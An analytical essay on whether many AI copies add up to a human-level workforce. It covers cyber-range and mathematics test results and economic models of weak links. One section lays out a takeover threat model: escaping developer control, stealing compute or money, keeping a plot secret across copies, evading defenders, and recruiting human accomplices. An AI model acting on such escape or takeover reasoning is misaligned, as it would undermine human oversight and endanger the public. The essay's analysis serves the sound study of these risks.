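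A headcount follows the sum rule, since each copy adds one worker to the total. Under the weakest-link rule, the group's result equals its lowest contribution, so an extra contributor may lower the result but can never raise it. The best-shot rule uses the highest contribution instead, so an extra contributor may raise the result and can never lower it. Hirshleifer's contributors are different people, but copies of one model have the same skills. Extra copies can raise the maximum only because agents often fail at tasks that they complete on another attempt, as Rabanser and colleagues found.

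Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If all five had to succeed, the chance would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed |
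|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under this arithmetic, millions of copies matter for a single task only when each attempt has a tiny but real chance of success. At 30 percent per attempt, ten attempts already give a 97 percent chance of at least one success, so ten million more copies would add almost nothing. At one in a million, it takes about 3 million attempts to reach a 95 percent chance. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of one model often fail together.

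### A simulated attack on a company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

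An employee who failed seven times out of ten would soon lose the job, but the same failure rate matters less to an attacker who needs only one success. In five attempts, the attacker would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once at the April rate, or 99 percent at the May rate. Ten attempts are too few to estimate these rates precisely. With 3 successes in 10, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 29 to over 99 percent.

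Mythos Preview evidently has every skill the attack requires, since it sometimes finished. It is less clear why some models never finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the record of a run doesn't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't do a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan. Another attempt might get past a lapse in planning, but not a step the model cannot do.

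By December, AISI had a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended.

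Even allowing for that head start, the result suggests that the number of copies matters less. One copy of either Astra model was enough, and repeated attempts did not help Sol. Once a model is this reliable, extra copies are useful mainly for attacking other networks at the same time.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics is a cleaner test of what repeated attempts can achieve. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of the many hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed. For a test described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. They had to write their answers in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that software could check them.

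GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

Repetition explains only part of that gain. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's prices were unknown at the time of the test, so its unsuccessful attempts in the original run went over the limit and cost about $550 each. One of the three extra solutions came from that run but had cost $405, which was also over the limit. Another cost $617, more than any attempt in the original run. Only the third seems clearly due to trying again. Astra failed at the problem in the original run and solved it on another attempt for $363, though the different setup may have helped.

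Astra solved two of the five problems every time it tried, and the other three only on some attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom also report 172 attempts on 56 other problems, all of which failed. If each of those attempts had a 5 percent chance of success, all 172 would fail about once in 7,000 times. At 1 percent, they would all fail 18 percent of the time. So Astra probably had no decent chance at most of these problems, but the test cannot distinguish a 1 percent chance from none, a difference that would be crucial for someone with a million copies.

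AI systems may soon solve problems that are now beyond them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

### When another attempt helps

Few real-world goals suit the best-shot argument as well as the Erdős problems do. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, a failed attempt costs a few hundred dollars, and no one is trying to stop mathematicians from succeeding.

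Without an automatic check, someone has to find the one good answer among the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another test of AI mathematics, First Proof, in which the systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The organisers needed 30 expert referees to judge 39 submissions. A million such attempts at a problem would be nearly worthless unless software could do most of the judging.

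Cyberattacks are easier to check, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. But a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Suppose that a failed attempt does so with probability a, and that they then shut the attacker out for good. An attacker with unlimited attempts, made one after another, eventually succeeds with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × a).

When p is 30 percent, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually if failures never raise an alarm. The chance falls to 81 percent if one failure in ten raises an alarm, and to 46 percent if half do. If every failure raises an alarm, the attacker gets only one attempt and the chance is 30 percent. Adding more copies cannot raise these limits. Many copies attacking at once might succeed before anyone responded, but they would also be easier to notice.

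AISI's results provide little evidence about this risk. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had no human defence team either, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

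Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, though not in fully hardened ones. But the model scored 52 percent for evasion, against 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had become better at attacking but not much better at staying unnoticed, and repeated attempts against a defended target depend on both.

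### Which parts of a takeover need only one success

None of these tests measures a takeover, so we have to rely on argument to divide a takeover into best-shot and weakest-link parts. Escaping from a developer's control looks like a best-shot task, since one copy that got out could start others elsewhere. So does stealing money or computing power, if any one of thousands of companies would do as a victim. Defenders then face a weakest-link task, because every company has to keep the attackers out.

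Secrecy is a weakest-link task, and it gets harder as more copies are involved. Suppose each copy involved in a plot has a one-in-a-million chance per day of giving it away. With a million copies, the chance of exposure on any day is about 63 percent. The plotters could tell fewer copies, but then most of the copies would not be knowingly working towards the takeover. Keeping the servers running is also a weakest-link task, because electricity, cooling and spare parts are all essential. Holding on to power is another if any one of several governments could reverse the takeover.

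The best-shot rule may fit many parts of a takeover, but it fits the whole poorly, because nobody can rehearse a takeover under real conditions and a failed attempt would alert the whole world. The argument is stronger for disasters short of takeover, since an AI system that could cripple hospitals or power grids would matter a great deal even if it could never govern.

Human helpers could fill some of the gaps. Mathur quotes AISI's list of what an attacker would still need to do outside the test, which includes first getting into the network and avoiding or outpacing its defenders. An accomplice on the staff might help with both. People could also do physical work and supply the judgement that Mollick thinks AI users need about where a system is reliable. Recruiting them is partly a best-shot task, because a few acceptances among thousands of approaches might be enough. But anyone who refuses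 could report the approach, and anyone who accepts could later betray the plan.

Uneven skills would matter least if humans were directing the AI copies. A small group with many copies could use them only where AI is strong and do the rest themselves, including deciding whom to trust. But in that case humans would be seizing power, and Karnofsky's argument is about AI systems that overpower humanity for themselves.

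## What "human-level" should mean: average skill or weakest skill

Counting AI copies as workers requires a rule for when a copy is human-level. Someone who judges a system by its average skill may start counting its copies years before someone who requires its weakest skill to reach human level. Until then, the two could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the system amounts to hundreds of millions of workers or none.

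### Ways to average a set of skills

Suppose an AI system has n skills with scores s₁ to sₙ, where 0 means no ability and 1 means human level. The generalised mean is a family of formulas that combine such scores into one number:

M = ((s₁ʳ + s₂ʳ + … + sₙʳ) ÷ n)^(1/r)

The exponent r determines how far strong skills can make up for weak ones. At r = 1, M is the ordinary average (the arithmetic mean). As r falls, low scores reduce M more. As r approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. At r = −1, M is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s₁ through 1/sₙ. As r falls without limit, M approaches the lowest score, which is the weakest-link standard.

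Consider a system with nine skills at 1.0 and one at 0.1:

| Mean | Calculation | Score | 300 million copies × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 9.1 ÷ 10 | 0.91 | 273 million |
| Geometric | 0.1^(1/10) | 0.79 | 238 million |
| Harmonic | 10 ÷ (9 + 10) | 0.53 | 158 million |
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.1 | 30 million |

The last column multiplies Karnofsky's 300 million copies by the score. This is crude, because ten workers who each have a tenth of a necessary skill don't add up to one worker who has it. A pass mark makes more sense, but the choice of mean then matters even more. If a copy needs a score of 0.9 to count as a worker, the arithmetic mean gives 300 million workers and the other three means give none.

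Averages are especially misleading when scores can exceed human level. Nine skills at 2.0 and one at 0 average 1.8, or nearly twice human level, for a system that cannot do the tenth thing. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that if intelligence means average performance across all possible problems, modern AI is already smarter than any human, because one person can learn only a small subset of those problems. The paper calls this result "somewhat controversial". It shows how much an average depends on which skills are included.

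### A test borrowed from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains of ability come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests, and which underlies most major IQ tests.

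Each domain is worth 10 percent of the total, divided among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth 2 each, and planning and adapting to unstated rules are worth 1 each. Graders use the best tests available, rather than a fixed exam, to decide whether a system can do the kinds of task described, so two graders might arrive at different totals.

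| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

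Storage here means learning new things and keeping them, while retrieval means recalling existing knowledge without making things up.

The 10-point cap prevents superhuman mathematics from making up for a missing memory. It also means that the average and weakest-link standards agree at 100 percent, because a system can only reach that score by passing everything. Below that they disagree, since a system could score 90 percent with zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

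Forecasts tend to use the total score anyway. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, estimates a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report this estimate but also say that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. A model could score 95 percent with half marks in one domain and full marks in the rest.

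Even a perfect score would not show that a copy could replace an employee. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure cognitive abilities, not specialised know-how, and that their score does not directly predict automation. A system that scored 100 percent would resemble a very capable graduate who had never learned tax law. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. The smaller weights can look odd, since planning is worth 1 point, the same as keeping a musical beat.

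*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates this kind of test highly for specifying which humans it compares machines with. But it leaves open whether a test item measures the same property in a machine as in a person. A person who repeats a list of words shows that they can remember it, whereas a language model may still have the list in its input.

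### Rescoring GPT-4 and GPT-5

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to taking an ordinary average of the ten domains. He argues that human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs long-term memory, so a system that lacks either kind of memory cannot make up for it by knowing more facts. He recalculates the scores for values of r between 1 and −1, then averages the results.

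| Exponent r | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the range | 7% | 24% |

(He uses 58 percent for GPT-5, where the current version of the Hendrycks paper has 57.)

GPT-5's 16 percent depends strongly on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. With a floor of 1 percent instead, the same formula would give about 39 percent. The 24 percent also depends on the floor, but less strongly.

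Most of GPT-5's drop under the geometric and harmonic means comes from one domain, long-term memory storage. Fourati imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 percent in that domain. By his formula, the arithmetic mean would rise only from 58 to 61 percent, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55 percent and the harmonic mean from 0 to about 50 percent. For GPT-5, then, the choice of average depends mostly on whether a worker needs long-term memory.

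Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with other tests. It gives GPT-5 a score of 24 percent, which is closer than 58 percent to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent. GPT-4's 7 percent is close to its 6 percent on another reasoning test. This evidence is weak because two models' scores on two different tests could match by chance, and scores on such tests change quickly. Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Visual puzzles also don't test whether a system will remember next month what someone taught it today.

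He also applies the method to 17 ordinary AI benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro did best of four models from 2025, with 67 percent averaged over the range. GPT-5.1's scores on the same benchmarks have an arithmetic mean of 58 percent but a harmonic mean of only about 11 percent, mainly because it scored 1 percent on MathArena Apex, a collection of very hard contest problems. Few people could solve those problems either, so this result does not show that GPT-5.1 is below human level at mathematics. A weakest-link score is informative about human level only if every skill is measured against what people can do.

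The result also depends on how finely someone divides the skills. GPT-5 scores 70 percent for on-the-spot reasoning as a whole, but when Fourati takes the geometric mean of that skill's five parts, the score falls to 19 percent with their original weights and 5 percent with equal ones. With enough subdivision, every system and every person scores zero on something. For example, a well-educated adult who can't keep a beat would fail a strict weakest-link test based on the full list.

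In August 2026, the Hendrycks and colleagues website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and newer models may have very different profiles. Weak skills can also improve quickly from one model to the next. In the figures that Fourati uses, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 percent, and Deep Think later scored 84.6 percent. If a skill like that were the last one missing, a weakest-link headcount could go from zero to hundreds of millions within a few releases.

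### Why a merely human-level worker may never exist

An AI system that met the weakest-link standard would probably be far better than people at many other things, as Aschenbrenner expected of coding. Grace made this argument earlier, in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), with the example that any human-level AI built that year would already have been much better than a person at arithmetic. AI Impacts' reference page *Human-Level AI* (2014) develops the same point and concludes that the first human-level system is likely to be superhuman in practice.

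This is a prediction about how AI will develop, and it could be wrong. It assumes that skills reach human level at different times and that the early ones keep improving. GPT-5 fits both. Khoja and Hiscott describe it as much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but it scored only 57 percent overall. The argument would fail if strong skills levelled off near human level while the weak ones caught up. It also gives no estimate of how large the advantage would be.

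*Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses "weak" AGI for a general-purpose system at average human level and "super-human" for one that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. Karnofsky presents his system as human-level, but it can do anything a remote worker can, which makes it much closer to "super-human" in this sense.

The weakest-link standard appeals to critics of the headcount because under it no AI copies count as workers until the slowest skill reaches human level, however many chips companies install. Epoch's count of 7 million digital workers would fall to zero, because GPT-5 fails at least one domain completely.

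But critics who judge AI by its weakest skill also give up an argument. Once copies meet this standard, they are at least as good as people at every skill, so uneven skills no longer make each copy worth only a fraction of a person, although shared failures might still hold the copies back. Waiting for AI to meet the standard may also be unsafe. AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies, and *Human ≠ AGI* holds that superiority in a few strategic domains is enough to make AI dangerous.

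A looser standard would count a system as human-level once it could compete with a person overall, with superhuman skills making up for missing ones. AI Impacts points out that a company may pay more for a microscope than for an employee, but nobody thinks microscopes will put people out of work or shape the future. A system can therefore be as valuable as a person without having the abilities that would justify counting it as a worker or a potential rebel.

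"Human-level" is also ambiguous about cost. Grace notes that people use the term both for a machine that can do what a human does at any price and for one that can do it at a human's price. AI Impacts asks whether a system that costs ten billion dollars a year to run should qualify. Such a system might pass every test of skill, but its owner could afford very few copies, so a large headcount requires low running costs as well as skill.

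### Weighting skills by the job

A third option is to judge a system only on the skills that a particular job needs. Each skill gets a weight for its importance in that job, and skills the job doesn't use get zero. For the system with nine skills at 1.0 and one at 0.1, everything depends on the weight of the weak skill:

| Weight of the weak skill | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
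| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

The same AI copy is a full worker in a job that never uses its weak skill, but a poor one in a job that relies on it. The number of workers that a group of copies adds up to therefore depends on the job.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that governments should pay attention to particular capabilities, such as expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, instead of an unspecified threshold for AGI. It notes that a system could be a national security concern even if it couldn't fold clothes or drive a car.

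The weights are hard to set, because an AI may not do a job the way a person does. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers use one ability to make up for another that is missing. A model can be given an entire codebase as input instead of learning it, or look up facts that it can't recall reliably. They consider these workarounds brittle and expect the first to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Long-term memory might therefore deserve little weight for an afternoon of programming but a lot for a year-long project, and Karnofsky's copies run for a year.

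His headcount argument requires judging the copies by their weakest skill rather than their average, but only among the skills their jobs need. To grow from 300 million to billions, the copies have to earn money and find more efficient ways to use hardware, and then they have to defeat humanity. Each of these jobs has essential skills, and extra copies can't supply one that is missing.

That standard is easier to meet than a test of every human ability, since the copies could manage without musical judgement, for example. It is harder in other respects, because a system that has to outwit intelligence agencies and experienced security teams would need some skills at expert level or higher, not just at the level of a well-educated adult. There is no agreed list of those skills, and a low score in one might slow the copies down without stopping them if they could put more effort into that part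 of the work.

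## Whether weak skills limit what strong skills can produce

Extra effort can make up for a weak skill in some kinds of work but not in others, depending on how the parts of the work combine. Economists were studying this long before language models existed.

### The O-ring model

A faulty rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and the economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after it in 1993. The economist Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains Kremer's idea: when a product needs many steps and each has to go well, small errors multiply. If q₁ to qₙ are the qualities of the n steps, from 0 for failure to 1 for perfect work, output is proportional to

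q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

When performance on each step multiplies, ten steps at 0.9 yield about 0.35 of the possible output, and ten at 0.99 yield about 0.90. A worker who is 10 percent better at every step therefore produces about 2.6 times as much. Research may work this way. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025) point out in *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* that William Shockley used the same mechanism in 1957 to explain why some researchers are much more productive than others.

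If an AI copy has a q of 1 on nine steps and 0.1 on the tenth, its output is 0.1. If q is the chance that a step goes right, a million such copies each making a separate product would produce about 100,000 good ones and 900,000 failures. If they all work on one product, each attempt still has only a one-in-ten chance of success.

In the model, weak skills limit output most where the quality of a step has a natural ceiling. A tax form can be no better than correct, so excellent work at the other steps can't make up for an error there. But one research idea can be worth ten times as much as another. If quality has no upper limit, doubling it at one step makes up for halving it at another, so superhuman skills can compensate for weak ones, provided that none is at zero.

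### How far one task can stand in for another

Economists measure this kind of compensation with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when more of one input easily makes up for less of another. The usual formula, the constant-elasticity production function, is a generalised mean like the ones for averaging skills. It has weights w₁ to wₙ, and x₁ to xₙ are the amounts of each task that get done:

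Y = (w₁x₁ʳ + w₂x₂ʳ + … + wₙxₙʳ)^(1/r), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose AI does half the tasks a hundred times as fast, the other half are done at the same speed as before, and both halves have equal weight.

| Substitution | σ | Output multiplied by | Limit if AI did its half infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | infinite | about 50 | none |
| Partial | 1 | 10 | none |
| Poor | 0.5 | about 2 | 2 |
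| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, the gain has a ceiling. Doing the fast tasks even faster can't raise it, and neither can adding copies that can do only those tasks.

Engineers have a similar rule for computers, Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Speeding up 90 percent of the work a hundredfold makes the whole about 9 times as fast, and even doing that 90 percent instantly would make it only 10 times as fast. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that took over cable soldering in a motor factory. The throughput of that production stage rose by 81 to 99 percent. But the stage had taken only 319 of the 3,197 seconds that each motor required, so the estimated gain for the whole process was about 5 percent. Even eliminating the stage would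 have produced a gain of only 11 percent.

If half the work is done a hundred times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of about 2. That matches the table's row for poor substitution, although under the law no task can replace another. Unlike in the bottom row, a worker who finishes the fast half early can spend the time saved on the slow half, but this only helps if the worker can do the slow half.

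### People with more time for what is left

In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb build their theory on this saved time. In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours evenly among several essential tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets. As in Kremer's model, output depends on the product of these qualities. When machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

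With ten tasks, k of them automated, and machines that achieve a fraction θ of the worker's old quality, output changes by a factor of

θᵏ × (10 ÷ (10 − k))^(10 − k)

| Tasks automated | Lowest θ at which output does not fall | Output multiplied by, if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 32 |
| 9 | 77% | 10 |

A machine can therefore be much worse than the worker at the tasks it takes over and still raise output. The size of the gains depends on the assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to time, which is unrealistic. A lawyer who spends ten times as long on a strategy rarely produces one ten times as good. But it is plausible that output rises when workers have more time for their remaining tasks. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the examples of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation, and a radiologist who spends less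 time sorting routine scans and more on complicated diagnoses.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up the share of a job's tasks that AI could do overstates how many workers it will displace, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Counting an AI that can do 90 percent of a job's tasks as 90 percent of a worker is the same mistake. They also find that companies may automate several tasks at once after a long period of automating none, even if the machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes how profitable it is to automate the next.

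Better results on the remaining tasks come entirely from a person who can do them. If another copy of the AI replaces that person, the extra time doesn't help with any task the AI cannot do.

### Why AI may do a step that people do better

It seems obvious that a company should give each step to whoever does it more cheaply. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show why this can be wrong. In their model, a person has to check what the AI produces, but if the AI does several consecutive steps, the person checks only the last. They call such a run a chain. If the check fails, the AI tries the whole chain again, so the expected human time is

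time for one check of the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the AI's chance of success at one step. In one of their examples, a job has three steps:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is judged separately, a person should do the first two and the AI should do the third, for a total human time of 35.4. But if the AI does all three, the expected human time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6, because the AI needs about four attempts on average and each takes only 4 to check. If a person did the second step instead, someone would also have to do or check the first, which takes 25 either way.

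An AI can therefore be useful at a step where it fails 70 percent of the time. But with the other numbers unchanged, it is cheaper for a person to do the second step once the AI's chance of success there drops below about 12 percent, and if that chance is zero, a chain that relies on the AI for the step never succeeds.

The example also assumes that failures at different steps are independent and that a check of the final result reveals any earlier mistake. Demirer and colleagues say that chains would still save time even if longer ones took somewhat longer to check. But a final check may miss the mistake, because a report based on the wrong data can still read well.

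The order of the steps matters too. In another example, two of four steps suit AI fairly well. If those two steps are next to each other, the AI does both and total human time falls from 28 to about 24. If a difficult step separates them, the company uses no AI. Progress can also look slow and then speed up suddenly. In a two-step example where AI quality runs from 0 to 1, raising quality to about 0.92 cuts human time from 14 to 10.3. Raising it further to 1 cuts human time to 4, because the AI can then do both steps in one chain.

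To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined a database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 US occupations with records of what people used Anthropic's Claude for. The database doesn't include the order in which people do the tasks, so the researchers used a language model to put them in sequence. They also used 525 groups of business processes whose steps practitioners had recorded in order.

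In the occupations, AI did an average of 1.45 tasks in a row, more than in randomly shuffled versions of the data. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one next to it, after the researchers controlled for the kind of occupation or task. They also expected people to use less AI where the steps suited to it were scattered, and they found this in the business processes but could not detect it in the occupations.

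Demirer and colleagues stress that these are associations, not causal effects. The business data are also limited, since by their count AI did only about 4 percent of the steps. The results suggest that the arrangement of work affects where people use AI, but they don't measure how much a weak skill reduces output. A run of one or two tasks is also much shorter than a year of independent work.

### Weak links in the whole economy

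In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) applies the same reasoning to economic growth. Computers can do huge calculations almost instantly, he observes, but people still have to choose what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. A desktop computer gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, Jones writes, yet nobody has become 100 million times as productive. He thinks growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

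In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), a study of how automation has contributed to US growth, Jones and Tonetti find that the productivity of machines and other capital at individual tasks has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation helps growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. They attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's summary of a seminar they gave, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The paper is preliminary, and an earlier abstract on Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) put the gap at 5 points, on a slightly different measure.

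From this history they project slow gains at first. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that the paper projects output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a possible growth explosion some time after 2100. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on Jones's essay for the view in its title. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), replies that even the paper's fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, is too slow. He expects at least 30 percent because he thinks automation will come sooner. Both sides can accept that weak links matter while disagreeing about how long they will last.

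Jones also warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but hasten its dangers, because breaking one link may be enough to do great damage. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

### Getting round a weak step

A company whose AI cannot do a step may be able to eliminate the step. Imas mentions "dark warehouses" abroad, which run around the clock with very few people because their owners designed them for machines from the start. Demirer and colleagues' theory of chains leaves out this possibility because it holds the list of steps fixed. Redesign works best when a step exists only because people used to do the job, so a warehouse can do without lights and wide aisles but still has to find the right parcel.

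If the step has to stay, the company can hire people for it, but it may need many of them. Suppose that Karnofsky's 300 million copies each worked at human speed and could do nine tenths of every job. Keeping them all busy would take about 33 million full-time workers to do the other tenth. If the copies worked ten times as fast, it would take about 330 million. At that point the supply of people limits output, and installing more chips doesn't increase it.

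It can also be hard to say what the people are needed for. Radiologists are still in demand, yet Willison's blog (2025) quotes Narayanan as saying that, as far as he can tell, nobody has identified a task at which radiologists beat AI. Narayanan suggests that describing jobs as bundles of tasks may leave something out, though legal and organisational reasons may also keep radiologists employed.

Weak steps may also disappear as AI improves. In the model in Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* (2021), automating part of a complex task raises demand for people to do the rest, so the scarcity of human work holds back growth. Automating the whole task lowers that demand and removes the limit on growth. Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) gives another reason why the last steps of automation matter more than the first. People often learn from one task how to do a related one, so they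 may keep doing some tasks that a machine could take over, in which case the first steps of automation add little or nothing to output.

Companies have a strong incentive to automate the last task in a job that still requires a person. In Imas's example, automating a task costs $10 million. The company still has to pay the worker if 19 other tasks require a person, but it saves the whole wage if this is the last one. Fixing a weak skill that holds back millions of AI copies would likewise be extremely valuable, though that doesn't guarantee anyone will find a way to do it.

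Once AI can do all the mental work, the bottleneck may move to physical work. In the economist Pascual Restrepo's model, AI with enough computing power eventually does everything that growth depends on. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, objects that movement and perception, which people find easy, take far more computation than reasoning does. In the paper's numerical example, machines take over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

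He calls his inputs rough, and the dates depend heavily on them. In his example, computing power grows by 22 percent a year, but Li found that the raw computing power of installed AI chips rose 2.6-fold in one year. If that pace continued, the 92 years would shrink to about 19, though nobody can count on such growth for two decades. Bara also considers the possibility that no amount of computing could automate some physical tasks, in which case people would remain necessary indefinitely.

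### How substitutable tasks really are

The elasticity matters most when copies cannot do some of the tasks at all. Suppose again that AI does half the tasks a hundred times as fast, but this time nobody does the other half. The formula gives 25 times the original output if σ is 2, and zero if σ is 1 or below.

Economists who apply the formula to AI tend to assume an answer. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below 1, which is what they mean by weak links. Demirer and colleagues do the same when they extend their model to the whole economy, and their derivation works for any value below 1. Neither assumption is a measurement of how well one task can replace another inside a job.

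Jones's comparison with transistors is indirect evidence for a low elasticity. If computing were half of all work, a 100-million-fold increase would multiply output by 10,000 at an elasticity of 1, but only by 2 at 0.5. Real gains have been much nearer to the lower figure. However, transistors are only one ingredient of computing, and older computers could do only a narrow range of tasks. How well calculation replaces human work is also weak evidence about whether an AI's skill at programming could make up for its poor judgement of people. A more direct test would compare how much faster AI makes programmers at writing code with how much more finished software they release.

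Substitution can also be easier across a whole economy than within one company. In Demirer and colleagues' model, every company needs all of its steps, so no step can make up for a missing one. The economy can still substitute, because production shifts between companies that use AI more and less effectively. Similarly, an attacker can substitute by picking a plan that avoids the AI's weak skills, even if that plan needs every one of its steps.

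### A workforce that cannot hire openly

Most of these theories describe companies that employ people. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a person uses the time that automation saves, and every chain in Demirer and colleagues' model ends with a human check. An AI population acting against humanity could not openly recruit the 33 million people in the example above, so a missing skill would limit it much more than it would limit a business.

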